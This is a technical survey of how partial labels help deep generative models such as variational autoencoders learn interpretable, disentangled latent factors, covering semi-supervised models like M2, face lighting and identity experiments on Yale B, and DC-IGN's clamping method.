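# Partial labels and interpretable latent factors in deep generative models

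## Latent codes, factors of variation and kinds of partial label

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, to produce new ones of the same kind. Many of these models generate each output from a latent code, a short list of numbers called latent variables. A small photograph of a face may have several thousand pixel values, while its code has only ten or fifty numbers. Ordinary training doesn't specify what each number should represent. One number might correspond to the angle of the light, to a mixture of the lighting and the smile, or to nothing.

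Since 2014, researchers have used labels to try to make the codes of deep generative models readable. Labels cost money, and some properties are hard to label, such as handwriting style, which has no obvious number to write down. In practice, then, the labels cover only some of the examples or some of the properties, and the rest of the code gets no guidance. The main question is how much of the code becomes readable this way. The example here is a collection of face photographs, which differ in who the person is, where the light comes from and what expression the face has.

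### From photograph to code and back

Most of the work builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) made from two networks in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Kingma and Welling assume that every photograph x was generated in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), which is usually an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each latent variable. Then a network, the decoder p(x|z), turns the code into a distribution over images.

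Inferring which codes could have produced a given photograph is harder than generating a photograph from a code. Computing the true posterior p(z|x) requires integrating over every possible code, which is intractable with a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies an approximate posterior q(z|x). For each photograph, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent variable.

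Both networks learn by raising one quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for that photograph. The first term rewards reconstruction, since it is high when the decoder, given such a code, assigns high probability to the original photograph. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Subtracting it favors encoder distributions close to the prior.

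The second term penalizes the information that latent variables carry. For a single latent variable, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). If a variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every photograph, the penalty is zero, but the variable carries no information about the photograph. A variable that specifies the lamp angle precisely, say with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds a penalty of about 3.8 units of log-probability, so it improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that.

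The ELBO is called a lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the photograph under the model. This holds because log p(x) equals the ELBO plus KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), and a divergence is never negative. The gap between the two is therefore exactly the encoder's error. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that raising the ELBO both improves the generative model, approximately, and moves the encoder closer to the true posterior. Neither effect specifically concerns factors of variation such as lamps or smiles.

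Drawing z directly from q(z|x) would block the gradients needed to train the encoder. Kingma and Welling avoid this with reparameterisation, computing each variable as z = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because ε does not depend on the encoder, gradients can pass back to it through μ and σ.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other without the encoder or the bound. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that an image came from the real data. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the value E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where the first average is over real images and the second is over noise. If both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its optimum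 at every step, the generator's images eventually follow the same distribution as the data, and D outputs ½ everywhere. This guarantee doesn't extend to real networks. If G trains too long without an update to D, it can map many noise values to the same image.

The VAE hybrids in later sections also include a discriminator, called by the more general name "adversary". In some, it detects fake images, as here. In others, it learns to detect an attribute, such as identity, in a part of the code that should not contain it.

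### Where the aim came from

A factor of variation is a property in which observations differ, such as identity, lighting direction or expression in the face collection. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe the usual view, in which some process picks values for a few meaningful factors and then renders an observation from them. The pixels record the resulting image but not the factor values that produced it. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses faces to make this point, since a person's identity is irrelevant to recognising an expression but may well dominate the image in pixel space.

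*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) was an early attempt to recover factors of variation without labels. Its goal was a factorial code, from which the input can be reconstructed and whose symbols are statistically independent, so that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. For each unit of the code, Schmidhuber trained a predictor to guess that unit's value from all the other units, and trained the unit to take values its predictor would get wrong. This encouraged each unit to carry information the others did not. The training was adversarial, more than twenty years before the GAN, although the experiments were small illustrations. Statistical independence does not ensure that a unit corresponds to a factor a person would recognise, such as lighting.

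At the other extreme, *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models* (Tenenbaum and Freeman, 2000) uses training images labelled with both the person and the lighting. The model gives each person one vector of numbers and each lighting condition another. Each pixel is a weighted sum of products, where each product multiplies a number from the person's vector by one from the lighting vector. The weights are the same for all images. The model is called bilinear because the image is a linear function of either vector when the other is fixed.

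They fitted the model to images of 23 faces under three lights, with every image labelled for both face and light. Then they supplied one picture of a new person under a new light. Starting from a guess at the face vector, the algorithm alternately solved for the best-fitting lighting and face vectors, and converged after 14 rounds. It could then draw the new face under the three known lights and the known faces under the new one. They judged the results by eye. Light and shadow looked about right, and the new face was slightly blurred. In a related test on head pose, with 15 possible poses, they trained the model on ten people and tested it on an eleventh. It classified 73.9% of images correctly, against 53.9% for matching each image to its nearest neighbour. All of this relied on upright, aligned faces under reasonable lighting.

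Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) stated the programme in general terms in *Representation Learning*, a survey whose journal version appeared in 2013. They distinguished disentangling from invariance. A feature for facial expression that is invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting, whereas a disentangled code stores it separately. Because one seldom knows beforehand which factors a later task will need, they thought it safest to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical. They believed the separation should come from vast quantities of unlabelled examples, but left open what training objective would produce it.

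### Disentangled, identifiable, interpretable

Disentanglement concerns how a code relates to the factors of variation, identifiability how it relates to the data and assumptions that produced it, and interpretability how well a person can understand it. Researchers in this field often claim all three properties as if they were one.

Locatello and colleagues note that "disentangled" has no generally accepted formal definition, but the common idea is that each factor affects only its own part of the code. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) make this precise in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* by splitting it into two conditions. Suppose the latent variable z₁ is meant for lighting.

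- Consistency: hold z₁ fixed, redraw all the other variables, and the lighting in the generated face never changes.
- Restrictiveness: change z₁ alone, and nothing but the lighting changes.

Formally, consistency holds if two faces generated with the same z₁, but with the other variables redrawn independently, have an expected squared difference of zero in lighting, as measured by a perfect measuring device. Restrictiveness holds if redrawing only z₁ gives an expected squared difference of zero, by the same measure, in everything except the lighting. The definition does not require the factors to be independent of each other.

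Neither condition implies the other. If z₁ alone determines the lamp's position but also opens the mouth, it is consistent but not restrictive. It is restrictive but not consistent if it moves only the lamp and z₂ moves the lamp too. The most common figure in the literature is the latent traversal, a row of outputs made by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. A clean traversal of z₁ is evidence only of restrictiveness, because checking whether z₂ also moves the lamp requires traversing z₂.

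A code is identifiable when the data and the modelling assumptions determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling the variables. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) defines a code as interpretable when a person finds it easy to understand and can predict how changing a photograph would change its code, and vice versa.

**Disentangled but not identifiable.** Suppose a model of face photographs has two latent variables, z₁ for lighting and z₂ for expression, with independent standard normal priors. If we replace them with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the decoder reverses the change before generating the face, the new variables have the same prior and the new model gives every photograph the same probability. Yet each variable now mixes lighting and expression. If training finds the version that separates them, the data did not determine that choice.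 Locatello and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) adds that several disentangled codes may look equally valid, so work on identifiability treats the code that matches the true generating process as the correct one.

**Identifiable but not disentangled.** Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in pixel space along which photographs vary most. If no two directions have equal variance, the data determine each one up to its sign, so two laboratories with the same photographs would find the same components. But suppose that only lamp height and smile width vary, and that raising the lamp and widening the smile both brighten the cheeks. These two changes are not perpendicular in pixel space, but the components must be, so at least one component mixes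 lamp height with smile width.

A code can be disentangled without being interpretable. Suppose a studio has twelve lamp positions and z₁ numbers them in a jumbled order, so that 1 is far left, 2 is nearly overhead and 3 is low on the right. Both of Shu and colleagues' conditions hold perfectly, since neither requires the values to run in a sensible order, but nobody could guess position 4 from positions 1 to 3. The factors themselves can also be unfamiliar to people. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* describes a set of videos for which the most disentangled code would be harder to read than a table of English object names and colour changes for each frame.

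A code can be **interpretable but not disentangled**. For example, a code for face images might have one number for the brightness of the left cheek and another for the right. Each number is easy to interpret, but changing a single factor, the position of the lamp, changes both.

The sources disagree about where a model should get a person's concepts. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) argues that informative, independent variables are not necessarily interpretable, and that the model should be given a set of predefined concepts. *Where and What?* (2021) admits that interpretability without labels "sounds impossible" but attempts it anyway, hypothesizing that people's concepts share general biases that a model can use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that disentanglement takes no account of a person's vocabulary.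 It also argues that recovering the factors that generated the data is not the same as matching the concepts a person uses, which the jumbled lamp numbers support.

Labels are attractive because one annotation can bear on all three properties. The label "lamp at 30 degrees" uses human vocabulary and a human scale, and it counts against any code from which the angle can't be read. How much labels help with each property depends on which labels are available.

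### Three kinds of partial supervision

Schmidhuber uses no labels and Tenenbaum and Freeman use a complete set, but many cases fall between the two. For example, a researcher might have 10,000 face photographs and a limited budget for labelling them.

An annotator might spend the labelling budget on all the factors for a few examples, recording the person, the lamp angle and the expression for 100 photographs and leaving the other 9,900 unlabelled. Every factor then has a name and a scale, but 100 photographs may not be enough for a model to learn to apply them to the rest.

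Alternatively, the labels may cover only some factors, so that every photograph comes with the person's name but none comes with the lamp angle or the expression. Shu and colleagues call this restricted labelling. The model learns the joint distribution of photographs and names instead of the distribution of photographs alone. Designs for this case usually divide the code in two. The labelled code, written y or s, is tied to identity. The residual code, written z, takes up all other variation, including lighting, expression, hair and background. The names do not indicate how z should arrange this variation internally. Without further measures, they also do not prevent z from carrying identity, a fault known as leakage.

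Some partial labels describe how two examples relate instead of recording a factor's value. In match pairing, the annotator supplies two photographs and states which factors they share, for instance that both show the same person, without naming the person. Shu and colleagues point out that it is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. In rank pairing, the annotator says which of two photographs has the higher value of a factor, such as the height of a lamp. People can often compare things that they could not measure. However, a ranking gives an order but no units, and a match gives neither. The factor's name still comes from the person who decided what the pairs should have in common.

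A real data set can be short of both labelled examples and labelled factors. For instance, a researcher may know the digit for only a few hundred handwritten images, and the slant and stroke width for none.

### The data sets

Six collections recur in the experiments, and they differ above all in how much anyone knows about each image.

- MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, labelled with the digit and not with the handwriting style. It is an easy test: Bengio and colleagues already reported an error rate of 0.27% for digit classification in 2012.
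- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has more than 600,000 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, with neighbouring digits and uneven lighting left in.
- Yale B, in its extended version, shows 38 people under 64 lighting conditions, with both person and light direction on record. It comes closest to the running example.
- dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), contains 737,280 computer-drawn images of a white square, ellipse or heart. It lists six factors, but colour has only one value, so what varies is shape, scale, rotation and the two coordinates of position. Each combination occurs exactly once, which makes the factors perfectly independent.
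- Shapes3D, by Burgess and Kim (2018), contains 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors (the hues of floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation), again with every combination present once.
- CelebA, which MMLab, a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, maintains, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. Smiling is one of the attributes. The direction of the light is not.

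## 2014–2017: Adding a labelled variable to the variational autoencoder

An ordinary VAE trains on images alone, so it cannot use a label such as "3". In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) added a variable for the digit. They mainly wanted to train a better classifier by using unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, for example when only 100 of 50,000 images had labels. One of their models also divided the code into a labelled part and a residual part.

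M1, the simpler of the two basic models, is an ordinary VAE followed by a classifier. The VAE trains on all the images but doesn't use the labels. Its encoder then converts the labelled images into codes, and the classifier learns to predict the digit from the code. This is easier than predicting it from the pixels, because a code has 50 numbers and an MNIST image has 784. But the labels are used only after the VAE has finished training, so they can't affect what any latent variable represents.

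### A generator that takes the digit as an input

M2 makes the label part of the generative process. Every image x begins with two independent draws: a class y, such as the digit 3, from a categorical distribution p(y), and a vector z from the usual standard normal prior p(z). The decoder takes both and produces a distribution over images, so the whole model is

p(x, y, z) = p(y) p(z) p(x|y, z)

If an annotator has recorded the digit, y is data, like the pixels; otherwise it is another latent variable for the encoder to infer. The encoder has two parts. The first, q(y|x), gives a probability for each digit. The second, q(z|x, y), takes an image and a digit and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z. After training, q(y|x) serves as the classifier, so M2 doesn't need a separate one.

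### The cost of a labelled and an unlabelled image

For a labelled image, the derivation of the ELBO goes through as before, with y treated as data alongside x. Kingma and colleagues write the result as a cost, so lower values are better:

L(x, y) = −E[log p(x|y, z)] − log p(y) + KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z))

The first and last terms are the two parts of the ELBO with their signs reversed, except that the encoder and decoder now also receive the digit. The term −log p(y) is constant for a given digit, about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally common. −L(x, y) is a lower bound on log p(x, y).

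An unlabelled image has two unknowns, y and z, and its bound is

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x, y, z) − log q(y, z|x)]

The encoder factorises as q(y, z|x) = q(y|x) q(z|x, y), so the last logarithm splits in two. For any fixed y, the average of log p(x, y, z) − log q(z|x, y) over z is just −L(x, y). What remains is −log q(y|x), and its average over y is the entropy H of the classifier's output, a measure of its uncertainty. The cost of an unlabelled image is therefore

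U(x) = Σ q(y|x) L(x, y) − H(q(y|x))

where the sum runs over all possible labels. Training computes what the image would cost as a 0, as a 1 and so on, weights these costs by the classifier's probabilities, and subtracts a credit for uncertainty.

Suppose there are three classes, with losses L of 90, 95 and 99, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted loss is 63 + 19 + 9.9 = 91.90. Subtracting the entropy, about 0.80, gives a U of about 91.10. With the three losses held fixed, U is smallest when q(y|x) is proportional to exp(−L(x, y)), which is Bayes' rule with exp(−L) in place of the joint probability of image and label. The probabilities become 0.9932, 0.0067 and 0.0001, and U falls to −log(e⁻⁹⁰ + e⁻⁹⁵ + e⁻⁹⁹), or about 89.99. The decrease of about 1.1 equals the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the best ones.

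Unlabelled images train the classifier through gradients that move q(y|x) toward the class with the lowest L(x, y). When L(x, y) is around 90, a gap of 5 between two classes gives odds of about 150 to 1, so a small flaw in the decoder can produce a confident mistake. The classifier also affects how the decoder is trained. U weights each L(x, y) by q(y|x), so an unlabelled image mainly trains the decoder for the class that the classifier rates most probable. If the classifier misclassifies a 7 as a 1, the decoder learns to produce that 7 when given the label 1.

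Unlabelled images can't determine which class is which. If classes 1 and 2 are equally common, swapping them throughout the encoder and decoder leaves U unchanged for every image. U also doesn't require the ten values of y to represent digits rather than ten styles of handwriting. Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2016) noted in *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders* that, in models of this type, dividing the code into y and z does not guarantee that y holds the digit, but a small number of labels can break the symmetry. In M2, the loss L(x, y) does this for the decoder by training it to produce the images that annotators called 3 when y is 3.

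The sum in U takes a lot of computation because every unlabelled image needs one evaluation of L per class, which means ten for digits and 38 for a collection of images of 38 people. Kingma and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Why the classifier needs its own loss

Adding up L over the labelled images and U over the unlabelled ones gives a valid bound for the whole data set, but the classifier q(y|x) appears only in U. The digits in the 100 labelled images don't need to be inferred, so these images never train the classifier directly. They affect it only by shaping the decoder, which determines the values of L that the classifier learns from on the unlabelled images.

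Kingma and colleagues fixed this with an ordinary classification loss on the labelled images:

Jᵅ = Σ L(x, y) + Σ U(x) + α E[−log q(y|x)]

The first sum and the final average are over labelled images, and the second sum is over unlabelled ones. They set α to 0.1 times the size of the data set. With 50,000 images and 100 labels, this gives the classification loss of each labelled image a weight of 50. They also note that the same loss follows from variational inference if the class probabilities are treated as unknown and given a symmetric Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Later critics did not accept that this loss is properly justified.

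### Why style ends up in z

M2 tends to encode handwriting style in z and leave the digit out, even though no label describes style. This happens because y and z are independent under the prior.

Averaged over all images of the digit 3, the KL penalty is the sum of two non-negative terms. The first is the information that z carries about which particular 3 it came from. The second is the divergence between the combined distribution of codes for 3s and the prior p(z), which is zero only if that combined distribution equals the prior. If this holds for every digit, z has the same distribution whatever the digit is, so it carries no information about the digit.

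Repeating the digit in z would thus add to the penalty without giving the decoder any information that y doesn't already provide. If each of ten equally common digits had its own separate tenth of the prior, the penalty would be at least log 10, or 2.3 units per image. Slant, however, can't be determined from y, so storing it in z improves the reconstruction by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

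But this is only an incentive, and 2.3 units is small compared with a total loss of about 90, so imperfect training could easily leave some digit information in z. Even if z is independent of the label, the meaning of a style coordinate can change with the label. The same coordinate could control slant for a 3 and stroke width for a 7. M2 gives the coordinates of z no more guidance than an ordinary VAE does. A label also fixes only what it records. If y records only that a face is smiling, the width of the smile goes into z with everything else, which is why some later designs give each label its own continuous part of the code.

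Kingma and colleagues checked the separation of y and z by generating images. They trained a model with a two-dimensional z on MNIST, fixed the digit, and varied each coordinate of z from −5 to 5. For all three digits they show, the writing is upright on the left and slanted on the right. They also encoded test images, kept z, and changed y to each of the ten digits, which produced a row of different digits in roughly the original handwriting. The same procedure worked on house numbers from SVHN. These images are good evidence that y controls the digit, but weaker evidence that z contains no digit information, which would take a probe to measure.

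### Error rates with 100 labels

For the classification test, Kingma and colleagues split the 50,000 MNIST training images into labelled and unlabelled sets, with the same number of labels for each digit, so 100 labels means ten examples of each digit. They combined M1 with a transductive support vector machine (TSVM), a classifier trained to place its boundary where there are few unlabelled points. The table gives test errors in percent.

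| Method | 100 labels | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 22.98 | 7.68 | 6.45 | 3.35 |
| M1 + TSVM | 11.82 | 5.72 | 4.24 | 3.49 |
| M2 | 11.97 | 4.94 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| M1+M2 | 3.33 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.18 |

With 100 labels, ten per digit, putting the digit inside the generative model was no better than training a classifier on M1's codes. An earlier method, AtlasRBF, beat both with an error of 8.10%. Stacking M1 and M2 reduced the error to 3.33%, far below anything else in the comparison. In the stacked model, M1+M2, M1 is first trained on the pixels, and M2 is then trained on M1's codes instead of the images. M2 then models only 50 numbers per image, which M1 has already arranged so that similar images lie close together, and the sum over classes takes less computation.

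SVHN was much harder. With 1,000 labels, M1+M2 misclassified 36.02% of the house numbers, compared with 54.33% for M1 with a TSVM. So a model can redraw a house number convincingly as any digit and still misclassify more than a third of them. The experimenter chooses the digit in the drawing test, but the model has to infer it from the image in classification. A labelled code can therefore give interpretable control over the output without reliably describing the input.

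### Specifying only part of a model

M2 has one labelled variable and one residual vector, but many problems have more structure. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (Siddharth, Paige and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to graphical models, which represent which variables depend directly on which others.

In a traditional graphical model, the modeller writes out every formula. For example, the face model in Jampani's thesis, *Learning Inference Models for Computer Vision* (2017), sets each pixel to (n · l) × r plus noise, where n is the direction in which that point of the face is turned, l is the direction and strength of the light, and r is how much light the skin reflects. The formula gives every variable a definite meaning. But it leaves out shadows and highlights, and an image of 96 × 84 pixels needs more than 48,000 latent variables.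 Jampani reports that standard inference routinely failed to find accurate values for them.

Siddharth and colleagues propose partially specified models as a middle course. The modeller names the variables that matter, such as identity and lighting, and states how they depend on each other. Neural networks learn everything else, including how the variables combine to form an image. Some examples have labels for the named variables, and the rest of the latent code remains entangled.

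The order of inference now becomes a problem. M2's encoder infers the label from the image and then infers z given the label. Suppose we want the reverse for faces, because a person is easier to recognise once we know how the light falls. The encoder is then q(z|x) q(y|x, z), with the unlabelled lighting in z and the labelled identity in y. When the annotator has named the person, the bound requires samples from q(z|x, y), the lighting given both the image and the person. By Bayes' rule,

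q(z|x, y) = q(z|x) q(y|x, z) / q(y|x)

but the denominator is an integral over every possible z, which is intractable.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a distribution that is available and reweighting the draws. Siddharth and colleagues draw S samples z₁, …, z_S from q(z|x) and give each the weight

w_s = q(y, z_s|x) / q(z_s|x) = q(y|x, z_s)

The weight of each sampled z is the probability that the encoder assigns to the known label given that z. If the correct person has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under three guesses at the lighting, those guesses receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the total weight. With several labelled variables, the weight is the product of their conditional probabilities.

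The estimated objective for one labelled image, which training now maximises, is

(1/S) Σ [ (w_s/Z) log( p(x, y, z_s) / q(y, z_s|x) ) + (1 + α) log w_s ]

where Z is the average weight. The last term replaces the classification loss. The exact value would be log q(y|x), and the average of log w_s is a lower bound on it. In the example, the average of the logarithms is −1.34, while the logarithm of the average weight is −1.10. The extra 1 beside α appears because the fraction now contains q(y, z|x) instead of q(z|x, y), and the difference between their logarithms is log q(y|x). For an encoder with M2's order, all the weights equal q(y|x), and the estimate reduces to the objective of Kingma and colleagues.

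They also avoided summing over classes for unlabelled images. Their encoder samples a label with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the class scores and produces a nearly one-hot vector that gradients can pass through.

On MNIST with 100 of 50,000 images labelled, the framework's error was 9.71% (±0.91), against 11.97% (±1.71) for M2. With 3,000 labels, it was 1.57%, against 3.92%. On SVHN with 1,000 of 70,000 images labelled, the framework's error was 38.91%, slightly worse than the 36.02% of M1+M2, but it didn't need M1+M2's separate stage of training. These experiments used M2's order of inference, so they show that the framework works in a case already solved but don't test the importance weights. Siddharth and colleagues describe them as a basic validation.

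They also varied how often they trained on labelled images relative to unlabelled ones. When labels were very scarce, using the labelled images somewhat more often than their share of the data improved test accuracy. Using them too often led to overfitting.

Siddharth and colleagues made better use of the added flexibility in a counting experiment. They pasted one to three MNIST digits onto each of 82,000 canvases and built a model in which the number of digit variables was itself a latent variable. A model that only had to count and place the digits got the count right about 85% of the time when a tenth of the images were labelled with their counts, and 99.8% of the time when all of them were. When the model also had to represent the digits themselves, using the MNIST model from the earlier experiment as a component, accuracy fell to about 76% with a tenth of the counts labelled and 85%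 even with every count labelled.

### Identity and lighting on Yale B

Siddharth and colleagues tested their model on faces using the version of Yale B that Jampani and colleagues had prepared. As *Learning Inference Models for Computer Vision* explains, this version leaves out images lit from 85 degrees or more to the side, above or below, because they are almost entirely in shadow. About 45 images of each person remain.

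Siddharth and colleagues made identity a categorical variable with 38 values and lighting a continuous variable. Other latent variables represented shading and reflectance. All the variables were independent under the prior. The decoder was not given the formula, so it had to learn how light, skin and shape produce an image. In the partially supervised version, six images of each person had labels, for a total of 228 images, or roughly 13% of the collection. Training drew equally on the labelled and unlabelled images.

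The identity error is how often the model picks the wrong person out of the 38. The lighting error is an angular distance between the predicted and true lighting directions, expressed as a percentage.

| Model | Identity error | Lighting error |
|---|---|---|
| All images labelled | 1.9% (±1.5) | 3.1% (±3.8) |
| Six labelled images per person | 3.5% (±3.4) | 17.6% (±1.8) |
| Jampani's hand-specified model | about 30% | about 10% |

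Removing most of the labels hardly affected identity recognition but made the lighting estimates more than five times worse. One likely reason is that to identify a person, the model only has to score the right one above 37 others, whereas it has to estimate the lighting direction accurately. With partial labels, the lighting estimates were also worse than those of the hand-specified model, which has a built-in formula for how light behaves.

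The 30% figure for identity is a poor comparison because Jampani's model had no variable for the person. It estimated a reflectance map, which the test matched to the closest reference map, whereas Siddharth and colleagues trained a classifier on the same people it had to recognise. Siddharth and colleagues read both baseline figures off a plot. In the conference reviews of *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, one referee doubted that the face baseline was "more than a strawman", and another objected that the paper compared its results on faces with only one earlier result. The published version kept the single baseline.

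Siddharth and colleagues also generated faces with the lighting fixed and the identity changed, and the reverse. The images look right, but they come from the model trained with all the labels. For the model with six labels per person, they report only error rates, which measure how well each labelled variable predicts its own factor. The error rates don't show whether the identity variable also affects the lighting, or whether the unlabelled variables still contain the identity.

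### When the label predictor and the generator disagree

M2 uses one network to predict the label and another, the decoder, to generate the image from it. On a labelled image, the decoder receives the annotator's label, and the classification loss trains the predictor q(y|x) separately. In *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints*, Hope, Abdrakhmanova and colleagues (2020) consider the case where every image has a label. The loss on unlabelled images, U, then disappears, and M2 splits into a generator and a classifier with no shared parameters. They argue that the generative model does not justify the added classification loss, although Kingma and colleagues offer a derivation of it. The two networks influence each other only through U, and there a flexible decoder can worsen the classifier's predictions.

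Their experiments support the worry about flexibility. On a toy task with two interlocking crescents made up of 6 labelled and 994 unlabelled points, M2 reached 98.1% accuracy with a two-dimensional z and 80.6% with a 14-dimensional z. On MNIST with 100 labels, its accuracy was 88.03% in the original version with one hidden layer, 83.32% with two layers and 47.05% with four. Adjusting α raised the four-layer network's accuracy only to 68.15%. A larger network should have been able to do at least as well as a smaller one, so M2's separation of digit and style seems to depend on a decoder of about the right size.

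The disagreement can also make the decoder ignore y and generate the same distribution for every label, even when the predictor is accurate. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020) call this functional collapse in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*. They expect it when two groups cover the same range of observations in different proportions, as when patients with and without a disease have overlapping test results. The same observation then needs a different value of z depending on its group. An encoder that must cover both values with a single bell curve fits badly, and training can lower the total loss by modelling the two groups as identical.

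They demonstrated this with points on a semicircle, where both groups lie on the same arc with different densities. The model learned the overall distribution well but generated the same points for y = 0 and y = 1. Poor optimisation is an unlikely cause, since they started half of their training runs from the true solution and kept the run with the best bound. A more flexible encoder learned two different groups, but it overfitted the few labels and modelled the overall distribution worse. For discrete labels, they suggest allowing the encoder at least one mode per class. Continuous labels have no such simple remedy, and with them the classification loss made predictions more accurate but the generated groups more alike. A face model with this problem would predict the lighting in a photo correctly, but changing its lighting variable would not change the generated image.

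One way to prevent a split is to have no separate classifier. In *Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder for Semi-supervised Learning*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2017) worried that a classifier's extra parameters would overfit a small set of labels. Their encoder produces two parts, v for the category and u for the rest, and the decoder rebuilds every image from both. On labelled images, a loss pushes v toward the correct label, but the decoder always uses the encoder's estimate of the category rather than the annotator's label. Li and colleagues admit that this simplest version depends heavily on the number of labels. A second version adds a reinforcement-learning signal so that v also learns from unlabelled images.

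Hope and colleagues went further and took the label out of the generative model. They train an ordinary VAE, with a predictor that reads the label from its code z, and maximise the ELBO subject to a condition:

average prediction loss on the labelled images ≤ ε

In practice, the objective is the ELBO minus λ times the prediction loss, with λ chosen on validation data. At λ = 0 this is a plain VAE. At λ = 1, with the usual logarithmic loss, training maximises a lower bound on the joint probability of images and labels. But an image contains so many more numbers than a label that the label has little influence, so useful values of λ are usually much larger than 1. Because the predictor and the decoder use the same z, a labelled image now trains a single code for both prediction and reconstruction.

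With 100 MNIST labels and two hidden layers, the prediction constraint alone gave 80.49% accuracy, below M2's 83.32% with the same architecture. The larger gain came from a consistency constraint. The model encodes an image, generates a new image from the code, encodes the new image, and has to predict the same label for both, which lets unlabelled images train the predictor too. Hope and colleagues also required the predicted labels to have the right overall frequencies. With these additions, accuracy rose to 91.93% with two layers and 93.78% with four, so the larger network no longer reduced accuracy.

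Hope and colleagues further raised the two-layer result to about 96.7% by reserving six latent variables for the shift, rotation, scaling and shear of the digit, and building the corresponding geometric operations into the decoder. These six variables have a clear meaning without any labels because the decoder fixes their effects, as it does for the light vector in Jampani's model.

On SVHN with 1,000 labels, their method reached 94.22% accuracy, compared with about 64% for M1+M2. Most of that difference comes from better networks, since a modern image classifier trained on only the 1,000 labelled images reached 87.7%.

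The prediction-constrained code also makes it harder to choose which digit to generate. M2 has a variable for the digit, so a user can request a 3 by setting that variable to 3. In the model of Hope and colleagues, each digit corresponds to a region of z. To generate a 3, they draw codes at random and keep those that the predictor assigns to 3 with at least 95% confidence. They consider it an advantage that a code's position in z reveals its digit, and they describe M2's z as having no apparent relationship to the label. But M2 was meant to keep z unrelated to the label, so that a user could change the digit and keep the handwriting. Hope and colleagues also allow for a compromise, in which some coordinates of z predict the label and the others affect only the style.

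## 2015–2018: Separating identity from lighting, pose and style by clamping, swapping and adversarial training

M2 takes its label from a fixed list, so a version for faces could only represent the people in its training set. Between 2015 and 2018, several groups built models that compute the whole code from the image, including the part for identity. Such a model can redraw a new person's face under different lighting from a single photograph. It can also require less annotation, in some cases only labels for which photographs show the same person. But because every part of the code is computed from the same pixels, the part meant for lighting can end up encoding identity, and vice versa.

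### Batches in which only one thing changes

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) set out to learn a code that works like the settings of a graphics program, with separate numbers for separate properties of the scene. Their model, DC-IGN, is a VAE that compresses a 150 × 150 image of a face into 200 latent variables. They reserved z₁ for the horizontal angle of the face (its azimuth), z₂ for its elevation relative to the camera and z₃ for the azimuth of the light. The remaining 197 cover everything else, including identity, shape and expression.

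The training images were rendered from a 3D face model, which gave exact control over what varied. Each batch has 20 images that differ in only one kind of property. For example, one batch shows the same face in the same pose under changing light, and another shows different faces in one pose under one light. This grouping is the network's only supervision, so it never receives an angle in degrees. The method works like match pairing, but with 20 images instead of two.

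Training picks one of the four kinds of variation at random, and then a batch of that kind. If the batch is one in which only the light moves, the rest goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a code for each of the 20 images.
2. For every variable except z₃, the procedure replaces the 20 values with their average. Kulkarni and colleagues call this clamping.
3. The decoder rebuilds the 20 images from the altered codes, and the reconstruction error trains it in the usual way.
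4. The gradient for z₃ passes back to the encoder unchanged. For each of the other 199 variables, the procedure discards the gradient and substitutes the variable's difference from its batch average, multiplied by 1/100.
5. The encoder learns from these altered gradients.

Suppose the encoder gives z₁ a value of 0.5 for one of these images, and the batch average is 0.4. The decoder receives 0.4 for all 20 images, so it can't use z₁ to reproduce the moving light and has to use z₃. The encoder receives a gradient of 0.001 for z₁, which is the difference of 0.1 multiplied by 1/100, and this moves its output slightly toward 0.4. The factor of 1/100 was found by trial and error. The gradient has to stay much weaker than the reconstruction signal to avoid overwhelming it.

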